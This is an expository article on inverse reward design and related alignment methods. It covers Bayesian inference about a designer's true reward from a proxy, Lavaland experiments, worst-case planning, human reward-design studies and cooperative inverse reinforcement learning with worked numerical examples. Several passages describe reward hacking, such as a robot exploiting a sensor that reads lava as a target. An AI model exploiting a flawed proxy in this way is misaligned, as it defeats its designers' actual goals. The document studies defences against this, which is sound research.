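In the original model, the designer chooses a proxy noisily, and the robot that the designer imagines noisily follows whichever proxy it is given. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the difference explicit by fixing the imagined robot at β = 1 and giving the designer a separate β. He adds that the imagined robot could in principle follow any rule that turns a proxy into behaviour.

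The robot's β and the designer's β have different effects. Suppose the designer can write only (−1, −2, 0) or (−1, 0, 0), and writes the first. An exact robot would always take D under this proxy, while a robot with β = 1 takes it 88 percent of the time. The two proxies lead to more similar behaviour in the second robot, so it learns less about the designer from the choice between them. With the designer's β kept at 1, the posterior moves from 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

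If the imagined robot is noisy, the designer also has a reason to write large numbers. Doubling the proxy to (−2, −4, 0) would raise the robot's chance of taking D from 88 to 98 percent, so a designer who wants D should prefer the doubled version. If the robot is exact, the two versions are equivalent. Which assumption is more realistic depends on how the designer works. A designer who tests each proxy on a planner that finds the best route will never see a difference between the two versions, so the machine should then infer nothing from the overall size of the weights.

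### The normalising constant

In the example, Z was easy to calculate because there were only two routes. In general, a designer could write infinitely many proxies, and for each one the machine has to solve a planning problem to work out how the imagined robot would behave.

The machine cannot leave Z out, because Z differs for each candidate true reward. Route D is worth −6 under all three candidates in the table, so without Z they would tie at 1/3 each. Z counts against the third candidate because it accounts for the better option the designer missed, a proxy for G that would have earned −4.

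Z also prevents a candidate from gaining probability just by giving every route a high reward. If both routes began with the same two extra squares, all the rewards would change, but the numerator and Z would change by the same factor, so the posterior would stay the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any constant shift in the features of the training environment.

Statisticians call this kind of likelihood *doubly intractable*. Besides the usual denominator in Bayes' rule, which cancelled in Ramachandran and Amir's random walk, there is a second sum, Z, inside the likelihood that is too large to compute and does not cancel. Mindermann and colleagues save some work by computing the imagined robot's paths once for each proxy and reusing them for every candidate, but the list of proxies must still be manageable.

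One way to approximate Z is to draw a random sample of proxies and add up their exponentials. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the candidate itself among them, as though the designer might have written down the true reward:

Z(w) ≈ exp(β × w·φ_w) + sum over the sampled proxies of exp(β × w·φ_i)

Here w is the candidate's list of weights, φ_i is the list of features the robot collects when it follows sampled proxy i, and φ_w is the list it collects when it follows w. The dot means multiplying each weight by its feature and adding the results.

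The 2017 paper prints the first term as w·φ_w, without β or the exponential. This must be a misprint, because it can make the probability negative. For the candidate (−1, −2, 0), the term would be −6 and the exponentials for the two routes add up to about 0.003, so Z would be negative. Hadfield-Menell prints the term with the exponential in his 2021 thesis.

He also suggests that the extra term helps because the largest term in a sum of exponentials is often close to the whole sum, and following w itself produces the behaviour that w rewards most. Suppose the random sample contains a single proxy, which happens to lead to D. Without the extra term, the estimate doesn't account for G, and the three candidates tie at 1/3. With the term, the route that the third candidate rewards most is included in its Z, and the belief in that candidate falls to 0.11, much closer to the correct value of 0.06.

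### Imagined demonstrations

The other approximation avoids proxies altogether and sums over paths:

Z(w) ≈ (sum of exp(w·φ) over all paths in the training environment)^β

With this Z, the likelihood is the one that maximum-entropy IRL would give for β demonstrations with the same average features as the imagined robot's paths. The machine therefore solves the training environment with the proxy, treats the resulting behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and runs ordinary IRL on them. β is higher when the designer is assumed to be better at writing rewards, so the behaviour then counts as more demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not find it surprising that this works, since they regard a proxy only as a statement about good behaviour in training.

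In the two-route example this gives exactly the same posterior as before, but the results differ when the candidate rewards penalise grass by different amounts. For example, a designer with β = 10 and an exact imagined robot would almost certainly steer the robot to D whether the true reward were (−1, −2, 0) or (−1, −50, 0), so the original formula rates the two about equally likely. The approximation instead uses the probability that a noisy walker would take D ten times in a row, which is 0.28 under the milder penalty and almost 1 under the stronger one. It therefore favours the stronger penalty by 0.78 to 0.22, though the designer has revealed nothing about the penalty's size.

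With the noisy imagined robot of the original model, the approximation errs in the other direction. Under the proxy (−1, −2, 0), the noise built into the model makes that robot take the grass route 12 percent of the time. The approximation treats these walks as demonstrations, and since nobody who disliked grass at −50 would walk on it that often, it nearly rules out the strong dislike. If the designer could choose only between the two proxies of the earlier example, the original formula would again leave the candidates about even.

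The lava weight is safe from both errors. No training path contains lava, so neither approximation can create evidence about it.

### The designer as a speaker

If someone says that some of the apples are red, most listeners conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all would have said "all". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe IRD as the same kind of pragmatic reasoning, applied to reward functions.

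*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard mathematical account of such inferences, the Rational Speech Acts framework. It starts with a literal listener, who knows only what words mean. A speaker makes a Boltzmann choice of words with this listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to draw inferences from that choice.

In their example, Alice says that she ate some of the cookies. Suppose she is equally likely to have eaten all of them or only part, and has just the words "some" and "all" to choose from. "Some" is true either way, so the literal listener still gives "she ate them all" a probability of 1/2. Suppose the speaker's value for a word is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener then gives to the truth, and β is 1. If Alice ate them all, she says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability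 1/3. If she ate only part, she has to say "some". The pragmatic listener who hears "some" concludes that she ate them all with probability

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4

The parts of IRD correspond to the parts of this story:

| Language | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|
| What the speaker means | The true reward |
| The words | The proxy reward |
| Literal listener | The robot the designer imagines, which follows the proxy |
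| Speaker | The designer |
| Pragmatic listener | The robot that runs IRD |

The imagined robot takes the proxy as its goal. This makes it even more literal than the literal robot in the park, which treated a walk as evidence about something else. The designer plans for the imagined robot, and the IRD robot assumes this when it reasons about the designer.

The comparison also explains why the machine learns about grass but not lava from the proxy. A listener can infer something from what a speaker left out only if including it would have helped the speaker. If Alice had meant "all", saying so would have been clearer. Similarly, a designer who wanted the short route would have done better with a different proxy. But adding a lava penalty would not have improved the robot's behaviour in a world without lava, so the machine can't infer anything from the penalty's absence.

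There is one important difference. Alice wants her listener to believe the truth, whereas the designer wants the robot to behave well and does not mind if the proxy is false. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, built a model of speech on the designer's aim. Their speaker advises someone who is picking mushrooms, and can either name a mushroom to take or state what a feature is worth, such as −2 for blue. The listener will make H choices after hearing the advice. The speaker can see the first patch of mushrooms but not the later ones, and values an utterance at

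reward in the visible patch + (H − 1) × average reward in an unknown patch

With H = 1, this is the reward design problem, and the visible patch is the training environment. If the listener knows H, the pragmatic inference is equivalent to IRD. In simulations, a listener who heard advice meant for one patch but assumed a larger H generalised too far and did worse than a listener who took the words literally. A listener who inferred H along with the reward avoided this mistake. An IRD robot could make the same mistake if it is wrong about which environment the designer had in mind.

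In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues compared the model with 99 participants, who acted as mushroom guides for tourists and gave 2,772 pieces of advice. Much as the model predicts, they mostly named a particular mushroom when the tourist would visit only one patch and described features when the tourist would visit more. But a speaker who cares only about the listener's behaviour should exaggerate when that helps, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. The participants regularly chose the true statement, even though the false one would have earned the tourist more.

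If designers are like this too, the numbers in a proxy are better evidence about the true reward than IRD assumes, and a robot that disregards an explicit lava penalty is making a mistake. The experiment doesn't settle whether they are, because participants chose from a menu of statements about values they had just learned, while an engineer who adjusts weights until the robot behaves as intended has less reason to care whether each weight is true.

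### A designer who knows about the inference

The IRD robot's inference is a best response to a designer who chose the proxy reward as a best response to a different robot, one that follows the proxy. Filan raised this mismatch with Hadfield-Menell and asked how many more rounds of mutual adjustment the model should include.

Hadfield-Menell replied that a designer who realised something was missing would do best to add it to the training environment. In the two-route example, suppose the designer adds a shortcut of length 2 with one square of lava, and the proxy still sends the robot along D. If the available proxies divide equally among the three routes and β is 1, the belief in (−1, −2, −10) rises from 0.47 to 0.96, because a designer who did not mind lava would have wanted the robot to take the shortcut.

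He also noted that people already choose test environments partly to show what they care about, which the model leaves out. A robot that accounted for this could learn from the choice of environment as well as from the proxy.

There is some evidence that people who design things for others think ahead in this way. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays so that another player could guess which door each key opened. A model in which designers only kept the player's walk short predicted the placements poorly, with a correlation of 0.32, while one in which they also anticipated what the player would infer reached 0.95. The game differs from IRD because the players' goal was common knowledge and the hidden fact was how the doors worked. The designers also knew that a person would be interpreting their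 choices.

Hadfield-Menell defends the simpler model on the grounds that it is meant for designers who are not thinking very hard. A designer who foresaw every environment and every inference would not need IRD, because the proxy reward would already be right.

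## How well has inverse reward design worked?

In the first tests of IRD, simulated robots using it entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally. This was partly because of how the IRD robots planned. Inference gives a robot only a range of possible true rewards, so it still has to decide how to act under that uncertainty. Later studies looked for ways to get better evidence from designers, and some tested real people.

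### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. The designer writes a proxy reward for a training map that is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The robot must then cross test maps that are 5 percent lava. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

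They tried this in four conditions. In the *side-effect* condition, the robot has a feature for each type of terrain, including lava. As in the two-route example, the training map contains no lava.

In the *reward-hacking* condition, a robot can collect a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not want. The robot has two sensors, each of which reports grass, dirt or target. The sensors always agree in training, so the designer's proxy could reward either sensor's reading and produce the same behaviour. On the test maps, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as a target. A literal robot may then head for the lava if its proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as a target.

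In the other two conditions, the robot is given no terrain features. It sees 50 numbers for each square, whose average and spread depend on the terrain. The designer wants to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. In the *raw-observation* condition, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 samples of the three familiar terrains to predict the reward from the 50 numbers. In the *classifier* condition, a program labels each square as dirt, grass or target, and the proxy assigns rewards to the labels.

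### Planning for the worst case

Ramachandran and Amir proved that acting on the mean of the posterior is best on average. But the mean doesn't reflect how uncertain the robot is. Suppose half the reward functions sampled from the posterior give lava a weight of −10 and the other half give it +10. The mean is 0, so the robot treats lava as harmless ground and walks through it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot score each path by its lowest reward across the samples and choose the path with the highest score. With the same samples, lava then counts as −10, so the robot goes around it.

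Some forms of caution are milder. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that knows the reward of every square except one, which lies on the shortest path to the goal. If the learner plans with the mean reward, the short path is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. If it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for its uncertainty, the value of the short path falls to 2.7, and the learner takes the detour.

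The worst case can apply to the whole path or to each step separately:

whole path: choose the path with the highest value of (lowest total reward under any one sample)

per step: choose the path with the highest value of (sum of the lowest reward under any sample at each step)

Suppose there are two unfamiliar terrains, lava and marsh. One sample gives lava −10 and marsh 0, and another gives lava 0 and marsh −10. A path over one square of each has a whole-path score of −10, because it is worth −10 under both samples. Its per-step score is −20, because that score uses the lava weight from the first sample and the marsh weight from the second. If a detour is worth −15, the whole-path planner crosses both terrains and the per-step planner takes the detour.

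The per-step version is more pessimistic, but it works better with few samples. If lava and marsh are both worth −10, the whole-path planner can account for both penalties only if a single sample contains both, while the per-step planner can take each penalty from a different sample. In a preliminary comparison, the choice between the two versions affected the results more than anything else, and the per-step version was substantially more robust.

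A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. Suppose one sampled reward function puts option A ahead of option B by 1 point, and another puts B ahead by 2. If the planner measures scores relative to B, A scores +1 and −2 while B always scores 0, so the planner picks B. If it measures relative to A, B's worst score is −1 and A always scores 0, so it picks A. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so without a sensible reference the choice would be arbitrary too. A planner that maximises the mean avoids this problem because shifting the zero changes every option's mean score by the same amount.

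Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the starting state is given zero reward, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If the average features from training are given zero reward, it tries to behave much as it would have in training. The third method subtracts the log of the path model's normalising constant, which compares each path with the others available under the same reward. The training average worked best, and they suspect this is because the test maps were so similar to the training map. They expect the best choice to vary by problem.

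### What the robots did

The robots that combined IRD with worst-case planning entered lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and the reward-hacking conditions. Results were similar with raw observations, although nobody had told the robot that lava existed. Many weightings of the 50 numbers fit the designer's behaviour on dirt and grass but give lava very different rewards. Some give it very low rewards, and worst-case planning steers the robot away from lava because of them. The researchers used both approximations from the previous section, sampled proxies and imagined demonstrations, and did not say either was better. They give no percentages in their discussion of the results.

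The classifier condition was much harder for every method. The program has no label for lava, so it labels each lava square as dirt, grass or target. On a map with several lava squares, it has a fair chance of labelling at least one as a target, and the literal robot then walks towards it. IRD also did worse, because the robot was looking for a linear reward on the 50 numbers, but the proxy's behaviour depended on labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers. The robot had to find a linear reward that imitated the labels and also work out how uncertain that reward was. With raw observations, the proxy was already linear, so the first task was much easier.

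These results show that the method can work, but the test was lenient. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, because the measure counted only entries into lava. The researchers also compared IRD only with a robot that had no caution. A simple rule against stepping on unfamiliar terrain might have done as well in the side-effect condition. The reward-hacking condition is more convincing on this point, because each sensor reading was familiar and only the combination was new.

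Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

The method also depends on having a candidate reward close to the true one. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward on those values would express what the designer wanted.

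No human designer took part in the experiments. The researchers picked the proxies at random in the two conditions with terrain features, and set the rewards themselves in the other two. The experiments therefore tested what a robot can do with a posterior, but not whether people write proxies the way the model assumes.

### Getting more from the designer

Mindermann and colleagues proposed asking designers to choose from small sets of proxy reward functions. In their flight example, the machine can offer Alice two reward functions that ignore stops. One leads to an 8-dollar daytime flight and the other to a 6-dollar overnight flight. Her choice of the daytime flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight, a preference her own proxy left out.

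To choose a question, the machine calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

The second term rules out questions that Alice would find hard to answer. Searching every possible set would take too long, so the machine builds each set by adding one reward function at a time. This worked as well as choosing the best of 10,000 random sets.

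The researchers tested the method on a choice among 100 flights, each with 20 features, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured *regret*, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in 100 new environments. After about five questions, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than full IRD. Full IRD did better on the first question, because choosing from every available proxy reveals a lot about the best behaviour at once, but its later questions added little information.

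These tests used a simulated designer that chose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5, and the machine assumed the same rule and β. Real designers would presumably fit that assumption less well. The method also doesn't help with lava, because every question is still about the same training environment.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the machine chooses the environments instead. After receiving each proxy, it searches a large collection of environments for the one in which a new proxy would provide the most information about the true reward. Alice would not have to think of lava herself, as long as the collection includes it.

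They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, with six features in its reward function. With simulated designers, the method led to significantly lower regret than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles where the current reward function made the car crash.

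He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. They had no known true reward, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as collisions and leaving the road. The rewards from their method caused the fewest violations on average. The method also found failures that broke none of the rules, including near misses that the experts rated as bad driving.

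The study in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* involved more people. Finding one set of weights that works in five environments can be frustrating, because a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. The researchers let people write a separate proxy reward for each environment, then multiplied the proxies' IRD likelihoods to infer a single true reward.

Thirty people recruited online designed rewards for a grid world, and 60 designed rewards for a robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person and a vase. Each participant saw the path the robot should take and adjusted sliders until the robot followed it. Across the two studies, designing separate proxies took 51.4 percent less time on average than designing a single joint one, and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments. Participants also found the separate proxies easier to write.

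In three follow-up studies with 80 participants each, separate proxies helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two terrains, the trade-offs were easy with or without separate proxies, and with all five, each environment was nearly as hard as the whole problem. On average, separate proxies reduced time by 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent across the follow-ups, less than in the original study.

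In the grid-world study, applying IRD to the single joint proxies reduced their regret. People had written these proxies, and the robot planned with the posterior mean, so neither simulated designers nor worst-case caution can explain the improvement. This is better evidence for the inference itself than the Lavaland results. The task was still easier than real reward design, because the participants did not have to decide what the robot should do.

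### Do designers behave as the model assumes?

A direct test of the IRD likelihood would give people a known goal, record which proxies they wrote, and compare how often they wrote each one with the model's predictions. The divide-and-conquer study had the right kind of data, but it measured time and regret and did not check how well the model fit them. It found that people finished faster in environments where more reward functions produced the desired path, as would be expected if designers keep trying weights until the behaviour looks right.

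Engineers seem to work in much the same way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers choose rewards for self-driving cars. Researchers described their process for eight publications, and in every case they had adjusted a linear reward function by trial and error. This supports the broad idea that designers judge a proxy by the behaviour it produces, but it does not test the exponential formula.

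Only one of the ten papers studied closely in the same survey fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the time step and the conditions for ending a run. A robot needs these details to interpret a proxy because they are part of the problem the designer was solving.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a written reward agrees with someone's preferences between different kinds of behaviour. The measure could help a designer catch a bad proxy, but it would not show which mistakes designers tend to make, and it depends on people reporting their preferences accurately.

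Closely related work on language models has not tested IRD's likelihood. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tried to recover the training goals of two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, after developers had trained them to produce less toxic text. The recovered rewards agreed closely with human judgements of toxicity. But the method inferred those rewards from the models' behaviour, so it was inverse reinforcement learning with the models as demonstrators. A test of IRD would start from the reward the developers chose.

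### Flawed proxies without a designer

Much of the recent work on misspecified rewards does not model the designer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations a known reference policy visits. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that satisfies this condition.

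For policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits, the worst case has a simple formula:

guaranteed gain in true reward = r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is how much better the new policy scores than the reference policy on the proxy, and χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. Gains in proxy and true reward are both measured in standard deviations. Suppose g = 1 and χ² = 2. If r is 0.9, the new policy's true reward is at least 0.46 higher than the reference policy's. If r is 0.5, the guarantee falls to −0.37, so the new policy might be worse. When the proxy is less reliable, the new policy has to stay closer to the reference policy to guarantee an improvement.

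The correlation does not constrain the reward in situations that the reference policy never visits, so the worst possible reward there has no lower limit. Lava and the pot of gold would both be examples. The method is therefore cautious for much the same reason as the Lavaland robot, but it uses a reference policy instead of the training environment and r instead of a model of the designer's skill.

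Liu and colleagues tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose, tomato watering and a language model task. In the language model task, a model with 70 million parameters provided the proxy reward and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies from an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and roughly competitive true rewards. The worst-case advantage is not very surprising, because they trained the policies to maximise worst-case reward.

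Nobody has a principled way to choose r. The researchers tried several values and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. They also tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It did well when the features were right, but worse when the true reward included features missing from training. In the pandemic task, for example, the proxy left out political costs. IRD has the same weakness when its candidate rewards omit something that matters.

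Other papers make more specific assumptions about the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the proxy as a weighted average of the true reward and a misleading feature that happened to earn reward in the training data. In one example, training on such a proxy produces fewer acceptable answers, even though the proxy had looked accurate. The two sensors in Lavaland fail in a similar way.

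*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) assumes that proxies err by being too optimistic, and uses human feedback to correct them. The original IRD model leaves out systematic errors of this kind. The method still did better than other repair methods in a grid world with a proxy that was deliberately too pessimistic. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead weakens the learning signal wherever the proxy is likely to be wrong.

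Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy would have to convey about the true reward before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. Their proxy depends on the agent's environment only through the true reward, whereas an IRD designer fits the proxy to a particular environment. They prove a lower bound on the information required, which is roughly

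bits needed to identify one safe outcome × number of safe outcomes the proxy must cover

The proxy has to cover many outcomes because the designer does not know in advance which ones the agent will be able to bring about. For an agent that maintains a company's software, one estimate is that describing a single outcome could take terabytes of data, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

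The bound relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but the value of one group still gives no information about the value of another. In Lavaland, a single weight covers every square of lava, so one well-chosen question could establish the value of lava everywhere. How worrying the result is depends largely on whether human preferences are closer to these independent groups or to Lavaland's shared weight.

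The bound also applies only to an agent that fully maximises one fixed reward function. Marklund and colleagues show that, even with a crude proxy, an agent under tighter limits can do better than it would with no information. They also recommend that agents keep learning what people want while working, by asking questions and taking feedback on what they have done.

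## Why would a helpful person not simply demonstrate the best behaviour?

A person who wants a robot to learn to make coffee might explain each step, show it where the backup supplies are, and let it try for itself even if the first cups are undrinkable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave these examples in their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. None of them is the quickest way to get coffee, but a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person makes coffee as well as possible, as if no robot were watching. The researchers proved that this assumption can fail when the person knows that the robot learns this way, because the best demonstration may then differ from the best behaviour.

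### The assistance game

Their proof uses an *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how those actions change the state, a discount factor, and a reward function

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a number or list of numbers that describes what the human wants. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and receive the same reward.

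In an assistance game, the robot's reward is always the human's actual reward, even while the robot is unsure what that is. The robot therefore has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, although neither learning nor teaching is a separate goal. The human teaches only to the extent that it increases their shared reward, whereas in research on optimal teaching the teacher's goal is for the learner to learn efficiently.

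A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it strange that both players know the prior over θ, since the human already knows θ itself. The human needs the prior to predict what the robot will conclude from an action. A real person would have to guess what the robot believed beforehand.

The apprenticeship version of the game has two phases. In the *learning phase*, the human and the robot take turns acting. In the *deployment phase*, the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence about θ. It therefore does best by acting on the mean of its posterior, as in the park.

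### Demonstration by expert

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use *demonstration by expert* for a human who always takes the action with the highest immediate reward and ignores its effect on the robot's belief, as the literal human in the park does.

IRL is the robot's best response to such a human because it infers θ by assuming the human behaves this way. Versions of IRL that assume Boltzmann choice are likewise best responses to a noisier expert.

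It doesn't follow that an expert demonstration is the human's best response to an IRL robot. If π_E is the expert's policy and br means "best response to", the theorem states that in some apprenticeship games

br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E

The inner br (best response) is the IRL robot's policy, and the outer br is the human's best policy when facing that robot. In such a game the expert and the robot are not in equilibrium, because the human could do better by changing policy while the robot kept its own.

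The human in the park could teach without losing any reward because the two routes were equally long, but in the example that proves the theorem, the human gives up some reward to teach.

### Paperclips and staples

The human and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human acts first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

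An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. Only if θ is exactly 0.5 does an expert make one of each. (All three choices are then worth 1, so this is how the example breaks the tie.)

The robot reasons backwards from this. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. On average, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, while 50 of each item are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips by the same reasoning. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because these are worth 50 and 90 of either item would be worth 45.

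Now suppose θ is 0.49, so that the human very slightly prefers staples:

| The human makes | Value | The robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The first row shows the expert's choice. By making one of each instead, the human loses 0.02 at once but gains 4.10 from what the robot does next. The expert's demonstration is accurate, since this human does prefer staples. But the robot can't tell from it whether the preference is faint or strong, and it gives up ten items to make only staples.

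The human's best response for any θ follows from the totals. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The human is indifferent between them when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

On the other side, making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, which is as good as making one of each when 92θ = 51, or θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, about 11 percent of the possible values, whereas an expert would do so at only one value of θ.

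This is an equilibrium only if the robot has no reason to change its replies once it knows how the human now chooses. Making 90 staples is worth 90(1 − θ) and making 50 of each item is worth 50, so the robot's best reply is 90 staples if its mean belief about θ is below 4/9. Its best reply is 90 paperclips if the mean is above 5/9, and 50 of each if the mean is in between.

| The robot sees | Possible values of θ | Mean | Best reply |
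|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0 to 41/92 | 41/184 ≈ 0.22 | 90 staples |
| 1 of each | 41/92 to 51/92 | 1/2 | 50 of each |
| 2 paperclips | 51/92 to 1 | 143/184 ≈ 0.78 | 90 paperclips |

These are the same replies as before, so neither player can gain by changing. The IRL robot happens to make the right things here even though its model of the human is wrong. When it sees one of each, it infers with certainty that θ is exactly 0.5. This is nearly always false, but the mistake doesn't affect what it makes. In other games, a pragmatic robot and a literal one would act differently.

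The human teaches only when the resulting gain is larger than what the human gives up by teaching. If θ is 0.445, the robot would ideally make 50 of each, which is worth 0.05 more than 90 staples. But the human would have to give up 0.11 to bring that about, so the human does better by making two staples.

Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and the IRL robot earn 69.00, and the equilibrium pair earns 69.27. If the robot knew θ from the start, the pair would earn 69.28. Teaching therefore captures nearly all of the possible gain over expert demonstration, but in this game that gain is under half a percent. The theorem shows only that expert behaviour is sometimes not the best demonstration, and its example doesn't show how much this usually matters.

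### When copying the expert is enough

Another reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper noticed that the human and the robot can make different things in this example, and asked whether the result depends on that difference.

A helpful person would simply demonstrate the best behaviour if the human and the robot each acted once and faced the same choice with the same rewards. An expert's action would be the best one for every θ that the robot still considered possible, so the robot would copy it. Both players would then earn the most they could, so no other demonstration could do better.

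The incentive to teach comes from the ten items that the robot loses by specialising, not from the size of its output. That loss means the robot needs to know how strong the preference is, whereas the human's own best action depends only on its direction. If the robot could make 100 of a single item, its options would be the human's options multiplied by 50, and the human would have no reason to depart from the expert's choice at any value of θ. At θ = 0.49, for example, making two staples would lead to 102 staples, worth 52.02, which is more than the 51 from making one of each.

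A helpful person can have a reason not to simply demonstrate the best behaviour even when the two players have the same abilities, if their situations differ in some other way. In the grid experiment described below, the human and the robot have the same moves, but the robot starts its own run from a random square, so it may have to choose between places that the expert never needed to compare.

Teaching can also help when the human and the robot work side by side. In a cooking game from Hadfield-Menell's 2021 thesis, both players can prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two portions of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Meat is a good first step for both recipes, so a literal human might start with it and leave the robot to guess which one is wanted. A human who considers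 what the robot will infer starts with tomatoes for soup and bread for a sandwich. The pair is then sure to finish in two rounds, when it might otherwise need three.

### Choosing an instructive demonstration

With three possible actions, the human's best response is easy to find by hand. In a larger problem, the human would have to work out what the robot would infer from every possible demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed an approximate rule for problems where the reward is a weighted sum of features.

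The rule relies on how IRL robots treat such rewards. A robot that assumes an expert looks for behaviour with the same feature totals as the demonstration, such as the same time spent near each landmark. The human can therefore work out the average totals that the robot would expect from someone with the true θ, and choose a demonstration that comes close to them without losing too much reward:

choose the path τ with the highest value of φ(τ)·θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

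φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, so φ(τ)·θ is the path's reward. φ_θ is the list of totals the robot would expect, and the term after η is the squared distance between the two lists. η sets how much the human cares about teaching. When η = 0, the rule produces the expert's demonstration.

Suppose a demonstrator has ten steps to divide between two places, A and B, and can switch between them freely. Each step at A is worth 2 points and each step at B is worth 1. An expert spends all ten steps at A and earns 20 points. A robot that assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1 would expect someone with these rewards to spend an average of 7.3 steps at A and 2.7 at B. If it sees all ten steps spent at A, the fit always improves as B's assumed value falls further below A's, so the robot concludes that B is as much worse than A as its prior allows.

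With η = 1, the rule picks eight steps at A and two at B. This earns 18 points and is best explained by a gap of log(8/2), or about 1.4, which is not far from the true gap of 1. With η = 2, the rule picks seven steps at A and three at B, and the robot infers a gap of about 0.85.

The squared distance stands in for the reward that the robot will lose by acting on a mistaken belief. The human wants to reduce that loss, but computing it for every possible path would take too long.

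### The grid experiment

To find out whether such demonstrations help, the researchers simulated both players on a grid. In the learning phase, the human steered from the middle of the grid. In an equally long deployment phase, the robot started from a random state and chose its own moves. Each feature was strongest at one point on the grid and faded with distance. The robot had the locations of these points and inferred the features' weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

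The researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights at random for each of two versions, one with three features and one with ten. For every set they compared an expert demonstration with one chosen by the approximate rule. Their main measure was regret. They also measured how far the paths predicted from the inferred rewards differed from those predicted from the true ones, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards themselves. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

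| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Difference in predicted paths | Distance between rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

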